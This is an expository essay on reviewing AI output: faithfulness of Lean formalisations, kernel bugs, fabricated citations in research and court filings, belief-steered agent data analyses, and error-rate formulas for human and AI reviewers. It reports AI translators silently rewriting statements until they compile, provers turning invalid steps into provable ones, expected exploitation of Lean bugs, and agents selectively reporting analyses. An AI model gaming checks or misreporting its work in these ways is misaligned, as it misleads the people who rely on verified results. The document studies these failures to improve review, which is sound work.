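Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI systems translate faithfully. They asked the systems to formalize 227 statements from four university textbooks, without proving them. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

To test these automated judges, three human reviewers scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, on the same scale. The judges had passed 46 of them, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 44 of those (96%). The number falls to 34 (74%) if every reviewer who gave a score must accept the translation, and to 32 (70%) if a missing score also counts as a rejection. The 44 include the theorem with `HasSum`, so the majority was wrong at least once.

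A translation can fail the stricter rules without containing an error. One exercise is to prove that a certain map between groups is an injective homomorphism. (A homomorphism respects the group operation, and an injective map never sends two elements to the same element.) The formal version states only that the map is injective, because mathlib's definition of the map already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. The reviewers scored this translation 7, 10 and 6. They disagreed about whether a formal statement has to spell out what a definition already guarantees. A team can settle that question before its review begins.

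The 96% also depends on how good the translator was. Among Aristotle's translations that compiled, the human majority found six unfaithful, and the automated judges had passed two of those six (33%), although six cases are too few for a reliable estimate. For another translator, an agent built on GPT-5.2, the counts from Zhang and colleagues imply a wrong acceptance rate of about 9%.

The same agent's results show that compiling is weak evidence that a translation is faithful. Lean accepted 198 of its 227 translations as well-formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of them did not match the textbook. The agent could read Lean's error messages and revise its translation until it compiled. These messages help a model find a statement that compiles, whether or not it keeps the original meaning. In one comparison, giving GPT-5.2 access to the messages and no other tool raised the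 number of compiling translations from 54 to 203, but the number that compiled without passing the automated judges also rose, from 9 to 76.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced compiling translations for 94% and 96% of the statements without any tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections, they found only four real errors, and most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge. But Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had passed. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

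Models are still poor at finding every defect in a translation. Feng and colleagues gave eight models 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, with the relevant context, and asked them to mark each mismatch. GPT-6 Astra, which was best at finding defects, found all of them in 34% of the faulty pairs, but in only 4.5% of the pairs with two or more defects. After correcting a defect that a model points out, a reviewer should therefore reread the whole statement.

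### When the translator repairs a mistake

Faithful translation matters most when the original claim is wrong, because a translator can turn a false claim into a true one. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (*LeanSide*, 2026) observed this in a linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and LeanSide translated each step into Lean and tried to prove it. It then translated the Lean version back so that students could see how it had interpreted each step.

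Experts judged 1,038 of the students' steps correct and 117 incorrect. The system had translated 18 of the correct steps unfaithfully (2%), but 22 of the incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases it had silently repaired a small error. For instance, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean cannot express that product, so it rejects the statement before anyone tries to prove it. The system then revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the student's error, even though its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

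If Lean could prove all 22 of these altered statements, 19% of the wrong steps would pass even with a flawless kernel. Translating the Lean code back into ordinary language gives students a chance to notice the alteration. The translation is based on the code alone, so it cannot simply repeat what the student wrote. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for the same failure on a larger scale. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems, altered each one to make it invalid, and had AI systems translate the altered steps into Lean. If an automated prover could prove a translation, the system must have changed the step's meaning.

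In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and drew a conclusion containing the number 45. The altered version replaced 45 with 51. A translator called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and every conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

All four specialised translators in the test often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the likely cause is training, which rewards specialised systems for producing correct Lean proofs. Anyone who uses Lean to check an AI system's reasoning step by step should therefore test the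 translator on steps known to be wrong.

### Reading a software specification

Engineers also use proof checkers to show that a program does what it should. The formal statement is then a *specification*, a precise description of what the program must do or must never do.

zlib is a widely used program library that compresses data. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI system rewrote it in Lean and proved the new version correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect in March, described the proof as covering every possible input. The slides of a second talk by de Moura, in May, show the theorem. If a user compresses some data and then decompresses the result, the original data comes back, at every compression level, provided the data is smaller than 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes).

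The size limit is easy to overlook, and the theorem leaves out other things a user might expect. It does not imply that the compressed data is smaller, since a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the condition. It also does not imply that the new version can open files that the original zlib produced. Evidence for these properties has to come from tests such as zlib's test suite, which the AI system's version also passed.

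Proofs about security can have similar limits. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, provided they run one task at a time and their input stays below a set size. Someone who wants to use the library has to check whether their program meets both conditions. Even if it does, it can still give wrong answers, because the proof only rules out memory crashes.

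Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Now that AI systems can write the proofs, people spend more of their effort deciding what the specification should require and reading it to see what it actually requires.

### The objections of 1979

Two papers from 1979 questioned whether people should accept proofs that only a machine has checked. Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* is about the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning go through all of it themselves. Since nobody could do that here, he thought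 those who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment with a machine. He compared them to an imaginary community that accepts a result because a genius called Simon says it is true.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that being able to survey a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. If another way of checking is reliable, people can use that instead. The comparison with Simon also fits a language model that just gives an answer better than it fits a proof checker, because anyone can read a checker's rules, run it again or write a second one. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole four-colour proof that the proof checker Coq accepted, so readers no longer had to trust special-purpose programs.

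But Tymoczko was right that people still have to trust the machine. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help and without any `sorry`. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.) Lean accepted the proof because of a bug in its kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that a second, independently written checker had also missed the error.

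A few days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes that this bug did not affect `comparator`. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a function outside the kernel that cuts up text.

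The chance of such a bug makes the conclusion less certain, just as doubt about a premise does. For ordinary proofs, it is probably much smaller than the chance of an unfaithful statement, which reviewers have found in a sizeable share of some systems' translations. But past experience may be a poor guide to AI-written proofs. Participants in Rute's discussion expect models rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts to learn to exploit its bugs. That is a good reason to recheck important proofs whenever Lean's developers fix a bug.

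The other 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, is mainly about software. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to reveal mistakes. They thought a machine's verification of a program was too long and dull for anyone to do this with it. They also argued that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to anything formal cannot be formal.

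One reply is that people now scrutinise the parts that many proofs share. Few people will read Alexeev's 1.2 million lines, but many use Lean's kernel and mathlib's definitions, which is why Buzzard could trust those definitions. Human readers also miss many errors. Buzzard overlooked a false claim in an AI-written text on group schemes, and an AI formalisation tool then found a counterexample.

This reply does not help with a definition or specification that only one project uses. It also does not answer the point about the informal step, since `comparator` can only compare a theorem with a challenge file that a person already trusts. A false result about a famous conjecture also attracts attention that one about an obscure lemma would not. Rute's proposal partly meets the objection. He wants the Lean community to publish challenge files for many open problems, so that people can examine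 and correct each formal statement before anyone submits a proof.

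## Checking a heuristic conclusion

When no proof covers a conclusion, the reviewer has to examine the evidence and reasoning directly. The reviewer can split the conclusion into separate claims, open each claim's source, check whether it supports the inference as well as the quoted fact, look for evidence against the conclusion, and derive the result again by a different method. The later steps usually take more work, but they catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

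In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave the agents survey answers from about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016, and immigration figures for those people's countries. In one agent's simplest model, support for public healthcare was 0.2 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population. Suppose the agent had stopped there and reported that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, citing this figure and an earlier paper with the same finding.

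### Splitting the report into claims

This imaginary report makes at least five claims:

1. In these data, support for public healthcare is 0.2 points lower for each additional point of immigrants.
2. The difference is too large to be due to chance.
3. Immigration causes the difference.
4. What holds for healthcare holds for the welfare state in general.
5. The cited paper found the same effect.

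Splitting the conclusion into separate claims takes a few minutes and catches ones that a reader would otherwise accept along with the rest. For example, the word "reduces" presents a difference between countries as an effect of immigration, and a reviewer who has confirmed the number may not notice. But the list can't show what the report left out. All five claims could look reasonable even if the agent had tried 99 other models and discarded those that gave different results.

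### Opening the sources

The 0.2 figure comes from the dataset and the agent's code. Miao and colleagues had each agent write a script that reproduces its main result, so a reviewer can run the script and compare its output with the report. This check catches an invented or miscopied number, but not a script that correctly computes the wrong quantity.

Someone checking a cited paper needs to find out whether it exists and whether it supports the claim, two questions that the CiteTracer framework separates (described in *MuninAI*, 2026). A search usually settles the first in a minute or two and is worth doing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references had always been impossible to find, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since language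 models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Peer review removed few of them. When the researchers followed preprints into journals, 85% of the non-existent references were still there.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes another audit, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one biomedical paper in 277 cited at least one work that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

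Both audits found that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ. For the biomedical archive PubMed Central, the estimate from Zhao and colleagues for August 2025 is about one non-existent reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found one or more in only one paper in 458 that year. The results probably differ because Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues counted every additional title they could not find, which may include garbled references to real papers. Automated checks also raise false alarms. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the Lancet team's system had a precision of 91%, so about one flagged reference in eleven was not a fabrication.

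Courts have the same problem. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI. The database can't show how common such errors are, because it leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A reviewer who only confirms that each case exists could miss almost half of these errors.

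Checking a citation requires opening the source, not just rereading the text. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in a New York trademark case who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally. Of the 60 cases cited in the brief, 14 did not exist. After further false citations, the judge decided the case against the lawyer's client.

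A second person's approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has opened the source either. In April 2026 an English prosecutor decided to continue a case against a child, and cited a non-existent judgment three times in the written record. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers discovered the error after receiving the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The High Court ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. The prosecution service says its policy requires people to review AI output, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*.

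Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read the source. This check is still needed when an AI tool retrieves real documents before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools in legal research. Visible sources do seem to help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. An explanation without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because it makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

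### From the quoted fact to the inference

A source can contain the quoted fact and still not support the conclusion. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-science researcher who doubted an AI system's evidence that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The researcher opened the source, which was a real paper, and found that scientists had injected curcumin into the blueberries, so the experiment was not evidence that ordinary blueberries contain it.

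VArify is a program for tracing such errors. It works with FoodAtlas, a collection of statements that software extracted from more than 155,000 papers. Each statement links two things, for example "oat bran contains linoleic acid". A language model combines these statements to answer questions about food and disease. An error can arise in three places: the answer may not match the statements the system retrieved, the system may have retrieved the wrong statements, or a statement may misrepresent its paper.

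The program draws the retrieved statements as a graph, with lines running from diseases through chemicals to foods. A reviewer can select a line to read its source sentence in the paper. To fix the evidence, the reviewer can remove a food, delete one of the program's search questions or change the term it searched for, and then ask it to answer again. One participant wondered why the program had found so little about heart disease, and discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After the participant chose "heart diseases" instead, the program retrieved more evidence.

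Six people with at least three years' experience in food science tried VArify for about an hour each. Lee and colleagues recorded how they worked but did not compare them with people using another tool, or measure how many errors they caught. The study therefore shows that experts can find and repair faulty evidence with VArify, but not that they make fewer mistakes. VArify hides the answer until the reviewer has seen a summary of the evidence, and two participants sometimes overlooked the checkbox that reveals the answer.

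A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends largely on what they already know. Curcumin in blueberries looked suspicious to a food scientist, but a layperson might have accepted it. If the retrieved evidence lacks a relevant fact that the reviewer doesn't know either, nothing on the screen will reveal the gap. Repair is also risky, because a reviewer who wrongly removes evidence that conflicts with their expectations may get a new answer that matches those expectations.

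In the immigration example, the model's output supports the 0.2 figure but not the word "reduces". The figure comes from comparing countries, and countries with many immigrants differ from others in ways, such as wealth, that may also affect support for public healthcare. A factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a *confounder*.

Two agents in the study obtained nearly the same negative estimates but interpreted them differently. One took them as evidence that immigration lowers support. The other suspected confounding and decided to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of stable differences between countries. Confounding is a sound objection, but the agent that raised it had instructions describing it as pro-immigration. A reviewer should ask whether it would have raised the same objection to a result favorable to immigration.

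### Looking for evidence against the conclusion

People who check an answer often look for evidence that confirms it. Before building VArify, Lee and colleagues watched five students check AI answers against tables of retrieved statements. The students started from the answer and searched the tables for matching entries. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

A better approach is to ask what the evidence would look like if the conclusion were false. If immigration does not reduce support, the negative result might depend on how the agent measured immigration. It could use the *stock*, the share of residents who are immigrants, or the *flow*, the number who arrive in a given period. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the question that had passed an AI review for major errors. With other choices held equal, using a stock measure cut the odds of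 a positive result to about a ninth, and using a flow measure raised them about fivefold. A reviewer who asks for the analysis to be rerun with flows instead of stocks therefore has a good chance of seeing the effect change direction.

Another test is to repeat the whole procedure on shuffled data. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among the countries and survey years, which removed any real connection with people's attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing effects, and the gap between them was 40% as large as with the real data. If a procedure finds an effect in shuffled data, finding one in the real data is weak evidence. But shuffling also breaks the link between immigration and wealth, so an analysis can pass this test and still be confounded.

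These tests catch results that depend on one convenient choice. They may take an AI agent only minutes, but someone has to know which alternatives are reasonable. They miss any explanation the reviewer does not think of.

### Why finding no flaw is not confirmation

Miao and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers look only at the finished analysis. They used four disputed questions: the one about immigration, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents a short statement of one belief and another 20 a statement of the opposing belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of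 the 100 to report.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they decided what to try next and again when they chose what to report. On immigration, the average difference between the two sides was 2.0 percentage points of support for each additional percentage point of immigrants. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same surveys, those with pro- and anti-immigration views differed by 2.8 points.

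An AI agent checked the reports and repaired some statistical errors. An AI reviewer using GPT-5.4 then passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis. They received a summary of the methods and decided whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. For 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), a majority of the three reviewers found no such error.

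The human reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by the AC1 statistic, was 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Since they passed 69% of the analyses on average, this corresponds to two reviewers agreeing about 60% of the time. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, with an AC1 of 0.52. It would have matched the majority on 31 if it had passed every analysis.

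A pass is evidence for a conclusion only if true conclusions pass more often than false ones. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides on any of the four questions, so a pass gives little reason to prefer either conclusion. It shows that the agent's choices were defensible, but other defensible choices would have led to a different conclusion. Of the 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, 71% gave a negative effect and most of the rest a positive one.

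Some pairs of opposing analyses may both have been right, because one estimated the effect of the immigrant stock and the other the effect of immigration flows. To test this, Miao and colleagues made every agent estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on one combined score for welfare support. Similar gaps remained, so differences in what the agents measured cannot fully explain them.

A more serious limit is that the researchers gave the agents strong beliefs, which most users would not do. Miao and colleagues cite two other studies in which hinting at a direction shifted agents' estimates only modestly. The size of the gap may therefore be a poor guide to everyday use. But the argument about review does not depend on that size, because a reviewer who sees one acceptable analysis cannot tell how many others the agent tried or why it chose this one.

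### Deriving the result again

In an independent review, a second person or AI system starts from the question and the data without seeing the first answer. This can catch poor choices in the analysis as well as mistakes in carrying them out. If the two results differ, at least one analysis needs another look, though the difference does not show which. Both analyses may share an error even when their results agree.

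Checking a figure in a company report with a second reading takes minutes, but re-deriving the answer to a causal question used to require other research teams. An agent in the study fit its 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68, and the whole collection of immigration analyses cost about $100.

Miao and colleagues use such a collection to calculate an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection, then

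m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

A result in the middle of the collection has an m-value near 1, and a result at either extreme has an m-value near 0. A *p-value* instead keeps the analysis fixed and measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. One human team reported a strongly significant negative effect of immigration, but its m-value was 0.03, so about 3% of the agents' analyses were as extreme. Of the 897 results from the human teams, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the collection.

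The estimate in the imaginary report, a drop of 0.2 points, is close to the collection's median of 0.17, so its m-value would be near 1. That counts against the suspicion that the agent picked an extreme result. The causal claim could still be false, because a confounder could push most of the analyses in the same direction. The m-value also depends on which agents produced the collection. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with a different model and software, the two versions agreed on whether a result was extreme for 93% of the human results. Even so, two language models may share tendencies learned from the same literature. A stronger check would use a method with different weaknesses, such as following the same people before and after immigration to their area rises.

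After these steps, a reviewer should correct the report. The surveys support the weaker claim that most reasonable analyses link more immigration to slightly lower support, and that a sizeable minority find the opposite. The surveys do not show whether immigration is the cause.

### Expert readers and informal proofs

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are heuristic conclusions too. Experts can read every step, so one might expect their review to be more decisive than a review of statistical choices. Google DeepMind tested this on open problems left by Paul Erdős. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that in December 2025 they ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. Its built-in AI verifier kept 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

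| Verdict | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Correct, but did not answer the intended question | 50 (25%) |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 (6.5%) |

More than two-thirds of the proofs that the AI verifier had passed were wrong. Of the 63 that experts found correct, 50 solved a problem Erdős had not meant to pose, often a trivial one. Usually the agent had given a technical term a valid but unintended meaning. In other cases the database, or Erdős himself, had misstated the problem. A reader who checked only the steps of these 50 proofs would have accepted them.

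The experts did not always agree on the steps either. Five mathematicians graded a proof that justified an important deduction by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this as common knowledge, while the fifth found it too vague and marked the proof incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a different proof of the same result. A reviewer who meets such a vague citation can ask for the theorem's name and exact statement, so that the claim can be checked against a source.

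The longest part of the work was checking whether the solutions addressed the intended problems and whether anyone had already published them. The team once counted nine new solutions that the agent had found by itself, but further searching reduced these to four. The other nine of the 13 were already in the literature. One problem was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved it. Checking whether a result is new requires different expertise from checking whether it is correct.

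The figures describe one system at the end of 2025. They are not a success rate on 700 unsolved problems because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and the 700 were only listed as open in the database. AI systems have improved greatly since then. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, in a test from September 2026, the newest model solved 2 of 68 problems chosen for their difficulty and mathematical interest, with every solution formally verified. Formal verification removes the need for experts to argue over a vague step, but it cannot show whether someone had already solved the problem, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues note.

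## Calculating what review does to the error rate

An organisation that reviews thousands of conclusions needs to know how many errors will remain. It can make a first estimate from the incoming error rate p, the wrong acceptance rate m and the wrong rejection rate f, but the result also depends on what happens after a rejection. The same reviewer can halve the error rate in a database that leaves out rejected figures, yet multiply the errors in a list of yes-or-no answers.

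### Errors among accepted conclusions

For a wrong conclusion to end up among the accepted ones, the AI system has to make an error (probability p) and the reviewer has to miss it (probability m). The share of all conclusions that are both wrong and accepted is therefore pm. A conclusion is correct with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer accepts a correct one with probability 1 − f, so the share that are both correct and accepted is (1 − p)(1 − f). The error rate among accepted conclusions is the wrong acceptances divided by all acceptances:

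pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table assumes a reviewer who accepts 40% of wrong conclusions, slightly more than the 30% in the earlier invented batch, and rejects 5% of correct ones. It shows what happens to 1,000 conclusions from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and to 1,000 from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Some counts end in a half because they are averages over many batches.

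| | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions accepted | 40 of 100 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct conclusions accepted | 855 of 900 | 940.5 of 990 |
| Error rate among accepted conclusions | 40 / 895 = 4.5% | 4 / 944.5 = 0.4% |
| Wrong conclusions rejected | 60 | 6 |
| Correct conclusions rejected | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 45 / 105 = 43% | 49.5 / 55.5 = 89% |

Review cuts the error rate among accepted conclusions by more than half for both systems.

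With the better system, the reviewer has only ten errors to find and 990 correct conclusions that could be wrongly rejected, and nearly nine in ten rejections are unfounded. An engineer who looked through them might blame the reviewer for getting careless, but m and f are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the system.

### When rejecting an answer reverses it

Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a source supports a claim. If the reviewer rejects a "yes", the record becomes "no". Every rejection of a correct answer then creates an error, and the total error rate after review is

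pm + (1 − p)f

The term pm covers the errors the reviewer missed, and (1 − p)f covers the ones the reviewer introduced. For the system that is wrong 10% of the time, this gives 40 + 45 = 85 errors per 1,000 answers, down from 100. For the system that is wrong 1% of the time, it gives 4 + 49.5 = 53.5 errors, up from 10.

Review lowers the total only if it removes more errors than it adds, so p(1 − m) has to be larger than (1 − p)f. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − m) gives the break-even condition:

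p / (1 − p) > f / (1 − m)

The left side is the odds that an answer is wrong before review. The right side is the reviewer's chance of rejecting a correct answer divided by the chance of rejecting a wrong one. For this reviewer, the right side is 0.05 / 0.60, or 0.083, which corresponds to a p of 7.7%. Review helps if the system is wrong more than 7.7% of the time and does harm if it is wrong less often.

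The condition is met when more than half of the rejections are right, so an organisation can test it by having an expert check a sample of the rejections, without measuring m or f. With the weaker system, 60 of the 105 rejections were right, compared with only 6 of about 55 with the stronger one.

As the AI system improves, the total error rate after review falls towards f, the share of correct answers that the reviewer reverses. A reviewer who reverses 5% of correct answers would give a perfect system a 5% error rate. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who misses 40% of its errors can reverse at most 0.6% of its correct answers, or about one in 165, without raising the total error rate.

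*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether statements were lies after seeing a model's prediction. When the model was right 90% of the time, participants were right only 76% of the time. They must have reversed between 15% and 27% of the model's correct predictions, depending on how many of its errors they caught. With a weak model, participants were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. A weak system leaves room for review to help but does not ensure that it will, because reviewers still have to tell right answers from wrong ones, and people are poor at detecting lies.

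Figures in a report have more than two possible values, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong figure may replace it with another wrong one. If c is the share of rejected wrong figures that the reviewer replaces with the right value, review lowers the error rate only if p(1 − m)c is larger than (1 − p)f. When c is 80%, the break-even point for the same reviewer rises from 7.7% to 9.4%.

### Leaving a question open or passing it on

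A reviewer who doubts a "yes" can leave the question open instead of recording a "no". This adds no wrong answers, and the error rate among the answered questions is again 4.5% for the weaker system and 0.4% for the stronger one. With the weaker system, it leaves 105 questions open and removes 60 errors. With the stronger one, it leaves about 55 open and removes only six errors, or about nine open questions for each error removed.

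If the reviewer escalates the doubtful cases to an expert who gets a share e of them wrong, the total error rate is

pm + e × (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

The part in brackets is the share of all cases that the expert receives. If e is 10%, the total for the weaker system is about 5.1%, compared with 8.5% when a rejection reverses the answer. For the stronger system it is 0.96% instead of 5.4%, so escalation prevents nearly all the harm but hardly improves on the AI's own 1%. The expert lowers the error rate only by being right more often than the AI on the escalated cases, and the stronger system was already right in 89% of those. These cases are also likely to be harder than average, so an expert's general accuracy is a poor guide to e.

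People who are less accurate than an AI system overall can still improve its results if they decide only the cases where they are more accurate than it is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater judged the factuality of statements correctly 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was correct 80.6% of the time. When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people decide those cases and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. These figures imply that people decided about 15% of the cases. The calculation should therefore use the AI's error rate on the cases people decide, which was 39.5% here, rather than its overall error rate of 12.3%.

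### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and a conclusion enters the database only if both accept it. If they miss errors independently, both will miss a given error with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In practice, an error that one person has missed is often one that the next person will miss too. A correlation ρ measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is then

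m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong conclusions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%, of them. Out of 100 wrong conclusions, the first reviewer lets 40 through. The second would catch 24 of those if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but catches only 12 with a correlation of 0.5.

A second reviewer may also reject correct conclusions. If one objection is enough to overturn the AI's answer, and the two reviewers are independent, the wrong rejection rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. Requiring both reviewers to object prevents most wrong rejections but lets more errors through. The next table compares these rules for yes-or-no questions, assuming the correlation between the reviewers' decisions is the same for wrong and correct answers.

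| When the AI's answer is reversed | Total error, p = 10% | Total error, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no review) | 10% | 1% |
| A single reviewer rejects it | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Either of two independent reviewers rejects it | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Either of two reviewers rejects it, correlation 0.5 | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| Two independent reviewers both reject it | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| Two reviewers both reject it, correlation 0.5 | 7.6% | 3.1% |

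Review makes even the weaker system slightly worse if either of two independent reviewers can reverse an answer alone. Requiring both to agree on a reversal improves even the stronger system a little. That gain disappears when the reviewers' mistakes are correlated, because they then often reject the same correct answers.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves a version of this for committees of any size. Requiring everyone's approval keeps out bad proposals, and requiring only one approval saves good ones, but correlated judgments weaken both protections. The paper also shows that the correlation can differ between good and bad cases, so a team that wants to predict how its committee will perform has to measure it in both.

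### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers who have never met can still make correlated mistakes, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the wrong figures in a database are misread digits, which each reviewer misses 5% of the time. The other half cover the wrong part of the company, and each reviewer misses those 75% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all the errors. The chance that both miss an error is the average of 0.05² and 0.75², or 28%, which is the same result as with a correlation of 0.5. A third reviewer with the same background would again catch mostly misread digits, so someone who knows how the company is organised would add more.

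People and AI systems also find some of the same cases hard. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses ten datasets to examine a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It reports that when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of cases, and people's independent answers tended to be similar to the AI's.

Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. This raises each person's m and can cancel the benefit of a second check. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a study with a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked no more of the automated decisions than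 one person alone.

Cymek's own experiments turned out better. Participants searched blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter E. People working alone found 40% of the letters, so two independent people of the same ability should find about 64% between them. Pairs who believed they were checking the same images one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, found 71%. Members of pairs showed no sign of loafing and each found slightly more letters than people working alone, though that difference could be due to chance. As expected from the formulas, the pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

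Using a second AI system as the reviewer does not avoid the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same evidence is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

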